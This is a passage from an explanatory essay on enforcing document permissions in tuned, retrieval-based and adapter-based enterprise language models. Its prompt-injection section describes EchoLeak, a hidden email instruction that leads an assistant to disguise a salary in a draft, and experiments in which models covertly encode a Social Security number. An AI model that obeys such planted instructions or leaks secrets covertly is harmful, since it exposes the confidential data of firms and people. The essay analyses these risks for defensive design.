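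Few companies have been able to try it, because Microsoft limited the preview to customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. Microsoft then decided to halt new tuning by 20 August 2026 while it moved the feature to another product, Copilot Studio, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Models that customers had already tuned were to keep running. Microsoft planned to preview the replacement in September and begin its general release in December.

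Microsoft has extended the rule to a newer service. In *Frontier Tuning* (2026), Ranveer Chandra, a co-author of Bhatt's, promises that "only people who could see the underlying data can access models built from it". The service uses reinforcement learning on a company's workflows and keeps learning as people use it. This makes the rule harder to apply, because a record of someone's work may have no carefully chosen access list. If Ben discusses Harlow with an AI agent, for example, the transcript should have the same restrictions as the acquisition files. The accounting firm EY plans to give one tuned agent to 75,000 tax professionals. Under the rule, all 75,000 must be able to read everything in its training data, so that data presumably excludes most client files.

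### When permissions change after training

The rule compares a list of people with a list of documents, and both lists change. If Ana leaves personnel work, the firm can remove her from the model's users the same day, without retraining. But suppose the firm notices that one of the ten engineering documents discusses Harlow's valves and moves it to the acquisition compartment. Ana and Chen may no longer read it, so they must give up the shared model until the firm retrains it on the other nine. Ana must also give up her own 110-document model, which was also trained on that document.

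Copilot Tuning does not make these corrections automatically. In an early overview, Microsoft warned that changes to a file's permissions don't carry over to the model, and that an administrator has to update the model's permissions separately. Microsoft's later admin guide says that the service copies the chosen files for tuning and records their permissions at that time. The agent's owner can change who may use it at any time, and Microsoft mentions no new check of those users against the files. Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning Expert Answers agent template (early access preview)* adds that information from files a company has removed may still appear in answers until the company retrains the agent. Microsoft also states that tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to see, but even if that is true when training ends, it may stop being true once the file permissions or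 the agent's users change.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. One fix is to keep a list of the documents each model was trained on and, whenever someone asks a question, check that the person is still allowed to read all of them. Even with a million documents this could be quick, because the system would need to check only the distinct access lists. This check would restore the guarantee, but a single reclassified memo could cut off a whole department's access to the model without warning.

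Revoking access has never made anyone forget what they have read, as a defender of the rule might add. But Ana may have opened only five of the 100 personnel files, while her model trained on all of them. If she keeps the model after changing jobs, she could use it to learn what is in the other 95.

### Access lists that are too broad

The rule protects only what the access lists protect, and many lists are wrong. Microsoft tells administrators preparing for Copilot to look for SharePoint sites that may be shared too widely. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that Copilot had let some customers' staff read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

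Tuning makes such mistakes worse. If someone accidentally gives all staff access to a salary spreadsheet, it might sit unnoticed in an obscure folder for years. But because all staff are allowed to read it, it would be eligible as training data for any model the firm builds. Correcting its access list later would not remove the salaries from models already trained on it.

The usual reply is that errors in access lists are an old problem and also expose the files themselves. Bhatt and colleagues say that companies must find and correct such errors, and they cite existing software for doing so. Under this rule, though, a company must make the corrections before training, and a careful review of a large document store could easily take longer than the tuning.

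### The cost of many models

If the firm tunes separate models for Ana, Ben and Chen, each of them can use a model trained on everything they are allowed to read. The trade-off between training on more documents and serving more users arises only because the firm wants people to share models.

Bhatt and colleagues accept that giving everyone a separate model would be too expensive for any large company. People with identical permissions can share one, but ten compartments can still produce 1,023 combinations of permissions. With adapters, the extra models need little storage, but producing them still takes considerable work. Microsoft estimated that preparing the data for each model in the original version of Copilot Tuning could take up to a day. Staff then reviewed training examples, sometimes in four or five batches, before training, which could take another day. Adding a new data source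 meant repeating this process.

For some purposes, a few models are enough. In one of Microsoft's examples, a legal department tunes a model on its own past briefs and templates so that it drafts contracts in the house style. The lawyers can probably all read that material already, so the rule hardly restricts them. It is far more restrictive in an organisation like an intelligence agency, where analysts have many different combinations of permissions and the purpose of training is to connect information held in separate compartments.

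### When a cleared user passes on an answer

Ben is allowed to use a model trained on the acquisition files. If he asks it for a note on valve suppliers and forwards the note to Chen, Chen may learn about Harlow even though the firm has followed the rule. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* similarly warns that Copilot users with legitimate access to sensitive data may share a generated document without reviewing it.

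Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by counting the recipient as a participant. When Ben drafts an email to Chen, the system should use only a model whose training documents both may read, which here is the ten-document model. When he writes to someone outside the firm, it should use a public model. This works when the system can identify who will read the text, but not if Ben copies an answer into a document and shares it a month later.

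The firm could also label what the model writes. Microsoft notes that text from Copilot can inherit the most restrictive label among its sources. A retrieval system has a record of which documents it used, but a tuned model does not. To be safe, the firm would have to restrict every answer from Ben's model, even a spelling correction, to people who may read all 60 of its training documents.

An organisation that clears employees has decided to trust them with secrets they could always repeat, but a tuned model may lead them to repeat one unknowingly. Ben knows when he is copying from an acquisition file. If the model puts "a little over 40 million dollars" into a draft about valves, he may not realise that the figure came from such a file.

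## The view that restricted documents belong in a permission-checked store

A retrieval system would have recorded which file Ben's figure came from. People who favour retrieval want the weights to hold only what everyone may know, while restricted text stays in a store that checks the user's permissions every time. Ana, Ben and Chen could then share one model. Nobody would need to search for bicliques, because the system would find the right documents for each person when they asked a question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, works this way when it answers from a company's emails and files.

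### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small model then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that resembles the lists for passages with similar meanings. The program stores the embeddings and the passages in an index.

The index also has to store the access lists. A 40-page valuation of Harlow might become 80 passages, and each needs the valuation's access list or a pointer to it. If the program drops the list at this stage, it can't later check who is allowed to read each passage.

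When Chen types a question, the system confirms who he is and which groups he belongs to. It embeds his question and looks for the passages that are closest to it in meaning, leaving out any that he may not read. A common measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

$$s(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

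which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The system copies the best few passages into the model's input, or *prompt*, together with the question. The model writes an answer and usually cites the documents.

The search has to run with Chen's permissions. A less careful design gives the assistant its own account, which can open everything, and relies on instructions to the model about what Chen is allowed to know. Access then depends on the model's judgement instead of the access list.

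Citations need the same permission check as the text, because a title such as "Offer for Harlow, final" gives away most of the secret. Bertram's (2026) tutorial, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that citations and titles can still leak after an administrator has blocked the contents.

If Ana leaves personnel work, an administrator takes her off the access list, and her next search should find no personnel files. It may still find them if the system reads a copy of the list in the index, which stays out of date until the next update. Checking the original list for every passage avoids this problem, but in a large store it is much slower than reading the copy. A careful system can use both, narrowing the search with the copies and then checking the originals for the ten or so passages it is about to put in the prompt.

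### Why the filter should come before the search

Suppose Chen asks who makes reliable valves for low temperatures, and the system is set to retrieve three passages. The closest matches in the whole store are these:

| Passage | Compartment | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow valuation | acquisition | 0.91 |
| Board memo on Harlow | acquisition | 0.88 |
| Valve test report | engineering | 0.84 |
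| Supplier comparison | engineering | 0.79 |
| Design guide | engineering | 0.75 |

If the system searches first and filters afterwards, it picks the top three passages, removes the two about the acquisition and leaves Chen with one. If it filters first, he gets all three engineering passages.

Filtering after the search gives Chen a worse answer and leaks information about the restricted files. With the acquisition files removed, he would have received only three passages, and he could tell from the shortfall that something he can't see is close to his question. By varying the question and counting the sources, he could work out which subjects the hidden files cover.

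Write $S$ for the whole store, $S_a$ for the part that a user with access policy $a$ may read, and $\mathrm{top}_k(x, S)$ for the $k$ passages in $S$ closest to question $x$. The two designs retrieve

$$\text{filter first: } \mathrm{top}_k(x, S_a) \qquad\qquad \text{filter afterwards: } \mathrm{top}_k(x, S) \cap S_a$$

Only the first stays the same regardless of changes to the files outside $S_a$. With a model trained on public text, it therefore satisfies non-interference if we replace the training data in the definition with the store. Tiwari and colleagues' own design chooses among separately trained parts of a model. They impose the same condition by requiring that the choice use no information from domains the user can't access.

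Some engineers would retrieve a hundred passages, filter them and keep the best three. This makes shortfalls rarer, but passages from a compartment with many files on one subject can still fill all hundred places.

Filtering by permission before searching can still leak information about restricted documents. Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight. If the program counts words across the whole store, a batch of new acquisition files can make "Harlow" less rare and change the order of Chen's results. Training the firm's embedding model on restricted documents creates a similar problem, because some of their content is then stored in weights used for everyone's searches. The firm may want to do this anyway because, as Tiwari and colleagues point out, good retrieval may need a specially trained embedding model. The firm could avoid both problems by keeping a separate index for each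 compartment and training the embedding model only on public text, but each question would then require several searches.

### SILO

An early research version of the idea grew out of copyright disputes. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on text with little legal risk, such as court decisions, old books and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, including copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a datastore that the model retrieved text from only when in use.

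The low-risk text was plentiful but lopsided. Legal documents made up 86% of the public-domain portion, and the models did poorly on subjects that the collection hardly covered. Min and colleagues tried two ways of filling the gap from the datastore. One pastes retrieved text into the prompt, as office assistants do. The other, called kNN-LM, works one token at a time. It finds places in the stored text where the preceding words resemble the current ones, notes which token came next there, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

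$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda\, P_{\text{store}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the store. If the model alone gives "42" a 1% chance, the matches in the store give it 80%, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the combined chance is about 25%.

Min and colleagues compared SILO on 14 kinds of text with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk material. The token-by-token method closed 90% of the gap in perplexity, on average. Pasting text into the prompt also helped but did less well on unfamiliar subjects.

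SILO has no access lists, and all its users draw on the same datastore. A firm could add access lists by limiting matches to entries that the user may read. The token-by-token method would need a lot of storage at a firm's scale, because it keeps an entry for every token of stored text.

### What the store makes easier

Bell–LaPadula labels and access control lists (ACLs) have to be attached to objects, such as the documents in a store. Administrators can use the firm's existing ACLs, which auditors know how to inspect. One store can serve every combination of permissions, so the number of combinations hardly matters.

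Corrections are also easier. If the firm moves an engineering document to the acquisition compartment, Ana and Chen lose access to that document but keep everything else, and nobody has to retrain a model. Min and colleagues make the same argument about authors who want their work removed. The datastore's operator can delete a single example at any time, whereas methods for removing its effect from a model's weights aren't guaranteed to work and are hard to use at scale.

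An old chat, a cached answer or a summary that Ana saved last month may contain text from a file she can no longer open. For deletion to be immediate, the system has to apply the new permissions to those copies as well, or clear them.

Finally, the firm can trace an answer to its sources by logging everything that enters the prompt. The log is stronger evidence than the answer's citations, since a model can cite one passage and take a figure from another. If the weights hold nothing restricted, every restricted fact in an answer must have come from the logged material, apart from lucky guesses.

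The arrangement also protects well against the most dangerous of the three adversaries, the person with a copy of the weights, who gets only public knowledge. Someone who copies the store gets everything in it, but file servers carried the same risk before language models existed.

### What retrieval does not teach

The main objection, which Tiwari and colleagues share, is that retrieval is a poor substitute for training when a model needs to learn style, terminology or knowledge spread over many documents. They add that models often use retrieved text poorly unless they are trained to use it. They expect the best systems to combine training and retrieval.

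Synthesis across many documents is the hardest case for a permission-checked store. Suppose an engineer asks which design faults keep recurring in 10,000 old project reviews. Twenty retrieved passages can come from at most 0.2% of those reviews, and the pattern may not be visible in any of them. A model trained on the whole collection might have learned it.

A year after Tiwari's group, Bhatt and colleagues also said that fine-tuning embeds a field's knowledge more effectively than retrieval, and that retrieval should support fine-tuning rather than replace it. Their evidence is a 2024 case study on agriculture, so it supports the claim less strongly than it may seem to. The SILO result is partial evidence against the claim, since a datastore gave the model much of the vocabulary and phrasing it had missed in training. But SILO's best method was not the one offices use, and a model that predicts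 text well may still write poor reports.

These comparisons are also old by the field's standards. A current model can work as an agent, running many searches and taking notes before it answers, which probably weakens the objection about synthesis. Style is seldom secret, which weakens the objection about style. A firm can tune a model on templates that all its staff may read and have it retrieve the rest. The objection is strongest where the expertise itself is restricted, such as the feel for a subject that an analyst gains from reading thousands of compartmented reports.

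### When the permissions are wrong

Overly broad access lists are a problem here too. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Employees can often see more than anyone intended, through public links or group access that nobody has reviewed for years. In *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, published by Patient Safety Learning, a health worker describes logging in and finding that they could access HR folders and sensitive patient information.

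Before such assistants, these files were partly protected because they were tedious to find. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems "were built on an assumption that adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans." That friction doesn't deter an agent, because an agent doesn't get bored. Bargury also says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He has a product to sell, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. It also means a firm can't judge its exposure by how rarely staff found such files in the past.

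A fault in Copilot in early 2026 shows how a second layer of control can fail. Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to make Copilot skip it. Microsoft blamed a code issue that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft identified the problem on 21 January and has since fixed it.

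These were the users' own folders, and according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody had seen anything they weren't authorised to see. So the access lists worked, but the rule about what the assistant could process did not. Administrators can easily confuse these two controls. Bertram explains that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even when no Copilot rule uses that label.

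Labels can at least remain attached to information that leaves the store. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) asked Copilot to turn a conversation labeled highly confidential, about a fictional acquisition, into a Word report, and the report received the same label. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources.

The index needs protection too, because embeddings can reveal information about the text they encode. An engineer might miss this, since embeddings look like meaningless numbers, and store them on a less secure machine than the documents. Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan showed in 2020 that sentence embeddings reveal sensitive attributes, and in 2023 Haoran Li and colleagues described an attack meant to recover the whole sentence. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Inadvertent Context Leakage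 in Language Models* and note that such attacks usually need access to the embeddings or to the model's raw scores. Chen can't carry one out through a chat window, but an administrator with a copy of the index might. The safe course is to give every embedding the same access list as its passage and to delete the two together.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Even when all the permissions are right, a document in the store can contain instructions, and a language model may follow them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a serious case in Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, the search could bring up that email alongside internal files. The model would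 then follow the email's instructions and pass internal information to the outsider.

The employee didn't have to click anything. Any content in the prompt could leak, including earlier conversation and files Copilot had fetched. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and it has closed the route Ravia described.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports a later flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that attackers could exploit with one click from a user. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich announced three more in *ReLeak* that required no click. Microsoft had already released fixes in September and November, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

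In EchoLeak, the access lists worked as intended, since the employee was allowed to read both the email and the internal files. The problem came from putting both in one prompt, where a stranger's text could direct what the model did with the firm's text. The access lists didn't address this because they record only who may read a document, not how far to trust its author.

Many defences try to recognise the malicious text. Ravia's team got past Microsoft's classifier for this by using ordinary wording. Bhatt and colleagues object that all such filters work only some of the time. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement.

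### Replies with more than one reader

Bhatt and colleagues want to check the people involved instead. Suppose Ben emails Ana to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email telling her assistant to look up a colleague's salary. Ana asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches with her permissions, finds the salary in a personnel file, and disguises it in the draft as something innocent, such as a proposed date. Ana sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it.

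A filter on outgoing text would have only a date to check. Filtering incoming text is harder than it seems, because Ana's manager might ask for the same salary in the same words and be entitled to it. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule for tuned models to retrieval: everyone involved in an exchange must be allowed to read whatever the system retrieves for it. If $P$ is the set of participants and $S_u$ the set of documents that person $u$ may read, the system may search only

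$$S_P = \bigcap_{u \in P} S_u$$

A reply from Ana to Ben can therefore draw only on the engineering files. If Ben copies in someone outside the firm, replies can draw only on the files that person may also read. In a shared document, everyone who can open it counts as a participant.

The rule has an exception when Ana reviews drafts before they go out. The system may then ask her permission to use a personnel file, but she must consent before the file enters the prompt, since she couldn't have spotted the salary by reading the finished draft. If the assistant sends mail by itself, it must leave the file out.

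This suits a private mailbox, where the information is largely Ana's to share. It fits need-to-know less well, because an intelligence officer who is allowed to read a compartment usually has no authority to release it to a colleague. In an agency, the system would have to get permission from whoever controls the compartment or withhold the information.

The rule's scope is also unclear. In EchoLeak, the employee asked a private question and the attacker was not a recipient of the answer, so a rule that counts only recipients would have allowed the search. To stop that attack, the system would have to count the author of every retrieved passage as a participant. Then Ana couldn't ask the assistant to compare a supplier's email with the firm's internal price list, which is the kind of work people want an assistant for. A firm could make exceptions for such tasks, but each exception would again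 expose the assistant to planted instructions.

### Secrets in the prompt

A less restrictive design would let the assistant read the personnel file but instruct it to reveal nothing to Ben. Fairoze and colleagues tested this kind of instruction by giving eight commercial models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and telling each model never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number.

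The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained small models to predict the secret from the replies. They used 1,000 secrets for each model and length, collected ten replies to each prompt, and tested the small models on a held-out tenth of the data. The small models received only text, without token probabilities.

| Secrets recovered in full | 2 digits | 4 digits |
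|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 44% |
| Random guessing | 1% | 0.01% |

With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, against 10% by chance. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less than the others, with no measurable leak at four digits. The figures in the table come from the most revealing prompts and the best guessers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

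Fairoze and colleagues think that the models leak a secret by avoiding it. A model told to protect the number 42 tends to leave it out when listing two-digit numbers. In 500 numbers chosen evenly at random, 42 would have less than a 1% chance of never appearing, so its absence is a strong clue. Other numbers in the same prompt, which the model was not told to protect, did not leak. More emphatic instructions could increase the leakage. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits guessed correctly rose from 5% under a one-line instruction to 64% under a long confidentiality policy, though Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording.

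Leaked facts about people were harder to detect. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 selected facts about one user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained classifier judged which facts had been in the prompt. It identified 64% of the facts that were present but also wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent. A second model, which looked only for explicit mentions, identified 8% of the facts that were present.

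In the last experiment, the attacker planted instructions instead of waiting for clues. An assistant had a nine-digit Social Security number in its files, and the attacker's instructions were to encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its reply. Neither model had disclosed the number when asked directly, but with the planted instructions the researchers recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

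None of this harms a firm whose system filters documents first and shows the answer only to the person who asked. Ana may read every passage in her prompt, so its traces can't reveal anything forbidden to her. The passive attack also needs an instruction that singles out a particular value, and the attacker has to know the value's length, so an ordinary retrieved file would probably reveal much less than these numbers suggest. The risk is greater where a firm puts restricted facts in a prompt and relies on the model not to reveal them. Telling the assistant never to mention a particular salary to Ben may make that salary easier for him to infer, whereas the reply can't depend on the salary at all if the firm leaves the file out of the prompt.

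## The view that each compartment should have its own adapter or expert

An analyst who has read thousands of compartmented reports knows things that twenty retrieved passages can't convey. Some researchers therefore want to train models on restricted files, but keep what the model learns from each compartment in a separate set of weights. The firm would take a model trained on public text, freeze it, and train three adapters: one on the personnel files, one on the engineering files and one on the acquisition files. The system would attach only the engineering adapter when Chen asks a question, and both the engineering and acquisition adapters when Ben does. The firm needs one adapter per compartment, however many employees it has.

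### Why separate training gives non-interference

Tiwari and colleagues turned this idea into a complete design. They call each separately trained part an *expert*. If $w_0$ is the frozen public model and $d_j$ the records in domain $j$, then

$$e_j = \mathrm{train}(w_0, d_j)$$

so each expert depends on the records of its own domain and on no others. For a user with access policy $a$ and a query $x$, the system calculates its answer from the public model and the permitted experts:

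$$M_D(a, x) = F\big(w_0, \{e_j : j \in a\}, x\big)$$

Rewriting every acquisition file would not change Chen's expert or the inputs to $F$, so the design satisfies non-interference. The acquisition expert may be able to reproduce the Harlow files verbatim, but the system doesn't use it to answer Chen.

The experts can be small. Tiwari and colleagues tried five kinds of expert on GPT-2, from retraining all 117 million weights for each domain to adding a 14.1-million-weight adapter. The adapters predicted text almost as well as the fully retrained copies.

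The argument fails if $F$ itself has learned something from restricted records. With dozens of compartments, running every permitted expert on every question would be slow, and the irrelevant experts would make the answers worse. $F$ therefore has to select a few experts (*gating*) and combine their outputs (*aggregation*). Engineers normally train a model to do both.

### How the choice of experts can leak

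Many large models already contain experts, which their developers use to save computation. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small network called a router scores each expert, and the developers train the router and the experts together on all the data. Blocking the restricted experts doesn't stop restricted information from leaking, because the restricted records also shaped the router's scores for the permitted experts.

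Suppose the firm trained a router this way. The acquisition files discuss Harlow at length, so the router learned to send questions about Harlow to the acquisition expert and to lower the engineering expert's score. When Chen asks about Harlow's valves, the system blocks the acquisition expert and divides the work between the engineering expert and a public one. Routers usually turn scores into shares with the softmax function, which gives expert $i$ the share $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. With scores of 0.5 for engineering and 1 for public, engineering gets 38%. If the acquisition files had never mentioned Harlow, the engineering score might have been 2 and its share 73%. Chen gets a vaguer answer about Harlow than about other manufacturers because of files he isn't allowed to read.

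Tiwari and colleagues designed three gates that don't need such a router. One relies on the user to say which domain the question belongs to, and looks up how well each permitted expert predicted sample text from that domain. Another uses BERT, a public model, to turn the beginning of the user's text into an embedding. It then compares this with an embedding for each permitted domain and adjusts the result, because experts with more training data are often better:

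$$\text{score}_j = \phi_j + \lambda S_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the similarity, $S_j$ is the domain's share of the training samples, and $\lambda$ was 0.4 in most of the tests. The gate picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores, where $k$ is usually three.

Even a compartment's share of the files can leak information. Suppose Ana's question has a similarity of 0.5 to the 100 personnel files and 0.8 to the 10 engineering files. If the gate calculates shares from only the 110 files she may read, personnel scores 0.86 and engineering 0.84. If it also counts the 50 acquisition files, which she may not read, personnel scores 0.75 and engineering 0.83, so the order reverses. Ana's answers would then depend on the size of a compartment that is closed to her. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by counting only permitted samples.

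Their last gate is meant for very many domains. It groups similar domains into clusters beforehand and searches only the nearest cluster. For each query, it recalculates the centre of every cluster from the permitted domains. But the original grouping used all domains, so a change in a restricted domain could move a permitted one into a different cluster and alter which experts the user gets. This appears to break the strict definition. A firm with a few hundred compartments can use the second gate, which is fast enough at that size.

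For aggregation, the system runs the chosen experts side by side. It gives more weight to those that would have predicted the text so far:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \frac{P_j(x)}{\sum_i P_i(x)}\, P_j(y \mid x)$$

Suppose Ben has typed half a sentence about the offer for Harlow. If the acquisition expert assigns it three times the probability that the engineering expert does, their weights are 75% and 25%. If the acquisition expert then gives "42" a probability of 60% and the engineering expert gives it 1%, the combined probability is about 45%, calculated only from experts Ben may use.

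### Gains on Reddit and GitHub

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 with the 50 Reddit forums described earlier, and on OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, with 79 GitHub code repositories. They created hundreds of random access policies and compared the results with a model trained only on public data. On Reddit, access to a single forum lowered perplexity by 11.5% on average, and access to all 50 lowered it by 38%. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on all the data, with no access control, lowered it by 48%. On code, access to all the repositories lowered perplexity by 44–62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for the ordinary model.

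Separation reduced the possible gain by about a fifth on Reddit and by rather more on code. The delay was at most 1.9%, but only because three graphics processors ran the three experts in parallel. Merging the experts' weights into one set would avoid the extra hardware, but on Reddit it reduced the maximum gain from 38% to 29%.

Users also gained nearly as much without access to the forum their text came from, provided they had access to enough others. That is good news for Chen, whose permissions will never cover everything relevant. But it also suggests that much of the improvement came from style and vocabulary common to many forums, so the result is weaker evidence that experts deliver the specialised knowledge that would justify training on restricted files.

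### Activate, Merge and Union

Much of the value of training on several compartments comes from answering questions that draw on more than one. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of serving users who hold several permissions, using LoRA adapters on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In all three, the system selects adapters based on the user's permissions, so it uses no router.

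*Activate* trains one adapter per domain and switches on every adapter the user is allowed to use, averaging their effects inside the network. *Merge* also trains one adapter per domain, but combines their weights in advance for each set of permissions that some user has. *Union* trains a new adapter for each such set, on all the records that set covers.

To compare these schemes, they measured a *utility gap*. Take questions about the domains in a set $S_i$, and let $U$ be a measure of answer quality, such as the share answered correctly. The gap is the difference between the quality with the right adapters and with those for a set $S_j$ that has no domain in common with it:

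$$\mathrm{gap}(S_i, S_j) = \big|\, U(q \mid S_i) - U(q \mid S_j) \,\big|, \quad q \text{ from } S_i$$

They average this over all such pairs. If the acquisition adapter answers 70% of questions about acquisitions and the personnel adapter answers 10% of the same questions, the gap is 0.6. With access to two domains, Llama-3.1-8B had these average gaps in accuracy:

| Test questions | Activate | Merge | Union |
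|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| WMDP (hazardous science) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gap shrinks under Activate and Merge because users with permission get worse answers when the system combines their adapters. The low number doesn't indicate a leak, since users without permission get nothing from the restricted adapters under any of the three methods. On SimpleQA, the gap was about 0.5 with a single domain but fell to 0.20 when a second was added under Activate, so a user with more permissions got less benefit from them.

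Jayaraman and colleagues use the gap to audit whether a system enforces its permissions, but the gap can also be small because the domains resemble one another. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that they divided into ten domains with a clustering program, it was close to zero even though the system switched adapters correctly. They trained each model only once per setting, so small differences between Activate and Merge may be due to chance, but Union's advantage on SimpleQA is too large to explain that way.

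Union in effect applies the all-documents rule from Bhatt's group to adapters, and it has the same drawback that $n$ domains have up to $2^n$ combinations. The example firm has seven, excluding the empty one, but only three are in use, one each for Ana, Ben and Chen. Training those three adapters takes 110, 60 and 10 documents, or 180 in total, compared with 160 for one adapter per compartment. Covering all seven combinations would take 640, because each document belongs to four of them.

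Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations of compartments than the maximum. But an intelligence agency that grants officers access to compartments one at a time could still need thousands, and each officer with a new combination would have to wait for a training run.

*DOMBA* (2025) proposes using only two models instead of one per compartment. The two are trained on documents with different access levels, and each may cover many levels. The system combines their probabilities using an average that stays close to the smaller probability, such as the harmonic mean. If one model gives a secret a 90% chance and the other, which never saw it, gives 0.1%, the harmonic mean is about 0.2%. The secret is then unlikely to appear, but the system doesn't meet the non-interference standard because the restricted record still influences the answer slightly.

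### Combining adapters without spoiling them

A plausible cause of the poor results for Activate and Merge is that each adapter is trained as the only change to the frozen model. Averaging two adapters halves the correction each was trained to make and combines two corrections that were never trained together.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman and Van Durme measured how bad this can get. They trained one adapter for each of 21 websites and had four models complete documents from the adapters' training data. A retriever ranked the adapters by relevance to each document, and the system used the top one, two or three. The last column below shows the perplexity (lower is better) when the user had no access to the adapter trained on the document and the system used the best of the others.

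| Model | Best adapter | Best two | Best three | No access to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |

On three of the four models, adding a second adapter hurt performance more than removing the right one. Using only the best adapter works well if the answer lies in a single compartment and the retriever finds it, which it did 69–81% of the time.

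The retriever also has the flaw that Tiwari's group warned about. Fleshman and Van Durme fit it on samples from every group and apply the user's permissions afterwards. It learns which features of a text best distinguish the groups, so adding or changing a restricted group can alter the ranking of the permitted ones. A firm could fit a separate retriever for each combination of permissions, since fitting one takes little computation.

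*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) also selects adapters by similarity and permission, but without training a router. It stores each adapter with embeddings of its documents and uses the similarity scores to weight the adapters' responses. Lazier et al. report that on two datasets this matches or exceeds the best existing ways of mixing adapters.

*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) uses all the permitted adapters instead of choosing one. It runs the model once with each adapter and, for every possible next token, keeps the highest raw score. This suits secrets well because usually only one adapter strongly favors a particular answer. For example, the acquisition adapter might give "42" a high score where the engineering adapter scores all numbers about equally. The drawback is that the model needs a full run for each compartment the user may read.

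They tested it on translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The task requires knowing each database's layout, which is secret. They trained one adapter for each of three databases, then asked questions that covered one, two or all three. The score was the number of corrections a query needed, relative to its size. Their method averaged 0.21, against 0.78 and 1.88 for two earlier ways of adding adapters together. A single adapter trained on all three databases averaged 0.35.

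These numbers make the methods look better than they are. The adapter trained on all three databases wrote a fully correct query for at most 1.7% of the questions that spanned several databases. Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't give that percentage for their own method, but its queries for such questions still needed 0.2 to 0.4 corrections per element, and one mistake is enough to make a query wrong. They used a weak model, Llama-2-7B, and a current one would surely do better. Still, an adapter that had also trained on examples spanning several databases answered at least 98% of these questions correctly. So the main obstacle in this test was the lack of such examples, and keeping the adapters apart made little difference. In the firm, only Ben could write examples that connect engineering with acquisition, and those examples would form a new compartment with its own adapter. Nobody could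 write examples that connect personnel with acquisition.

Separate adapters do handle compartments that contradict each other. Alabdulkareem and colleagues note that such a contradiction may be deliberate, as when one compartment holds a cover story to protect a secret in another. A single model trained on both would learn conflicting accounts, whereas with separate adapters, a user without the more secret adapter gets only the cover story.

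### FlexOlmo

Adapters may also combine better if the trainers prepare them for it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, set out to help organisations that can't share data build a model together. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) or the University of Washington. Each organisation receives the same public model and adds one expert to it. During training, the public expert stays frozen next to the new one, so the new expert learns to work with it, and thereby indirectly with the experts that other organisations are training in the same way. Each organisation also trains one row of the router from its own data. To assemble the final model, an engineer puts the experts side by side and stacks the router rows. (Other researchers form such modules while they train the base model itself.)

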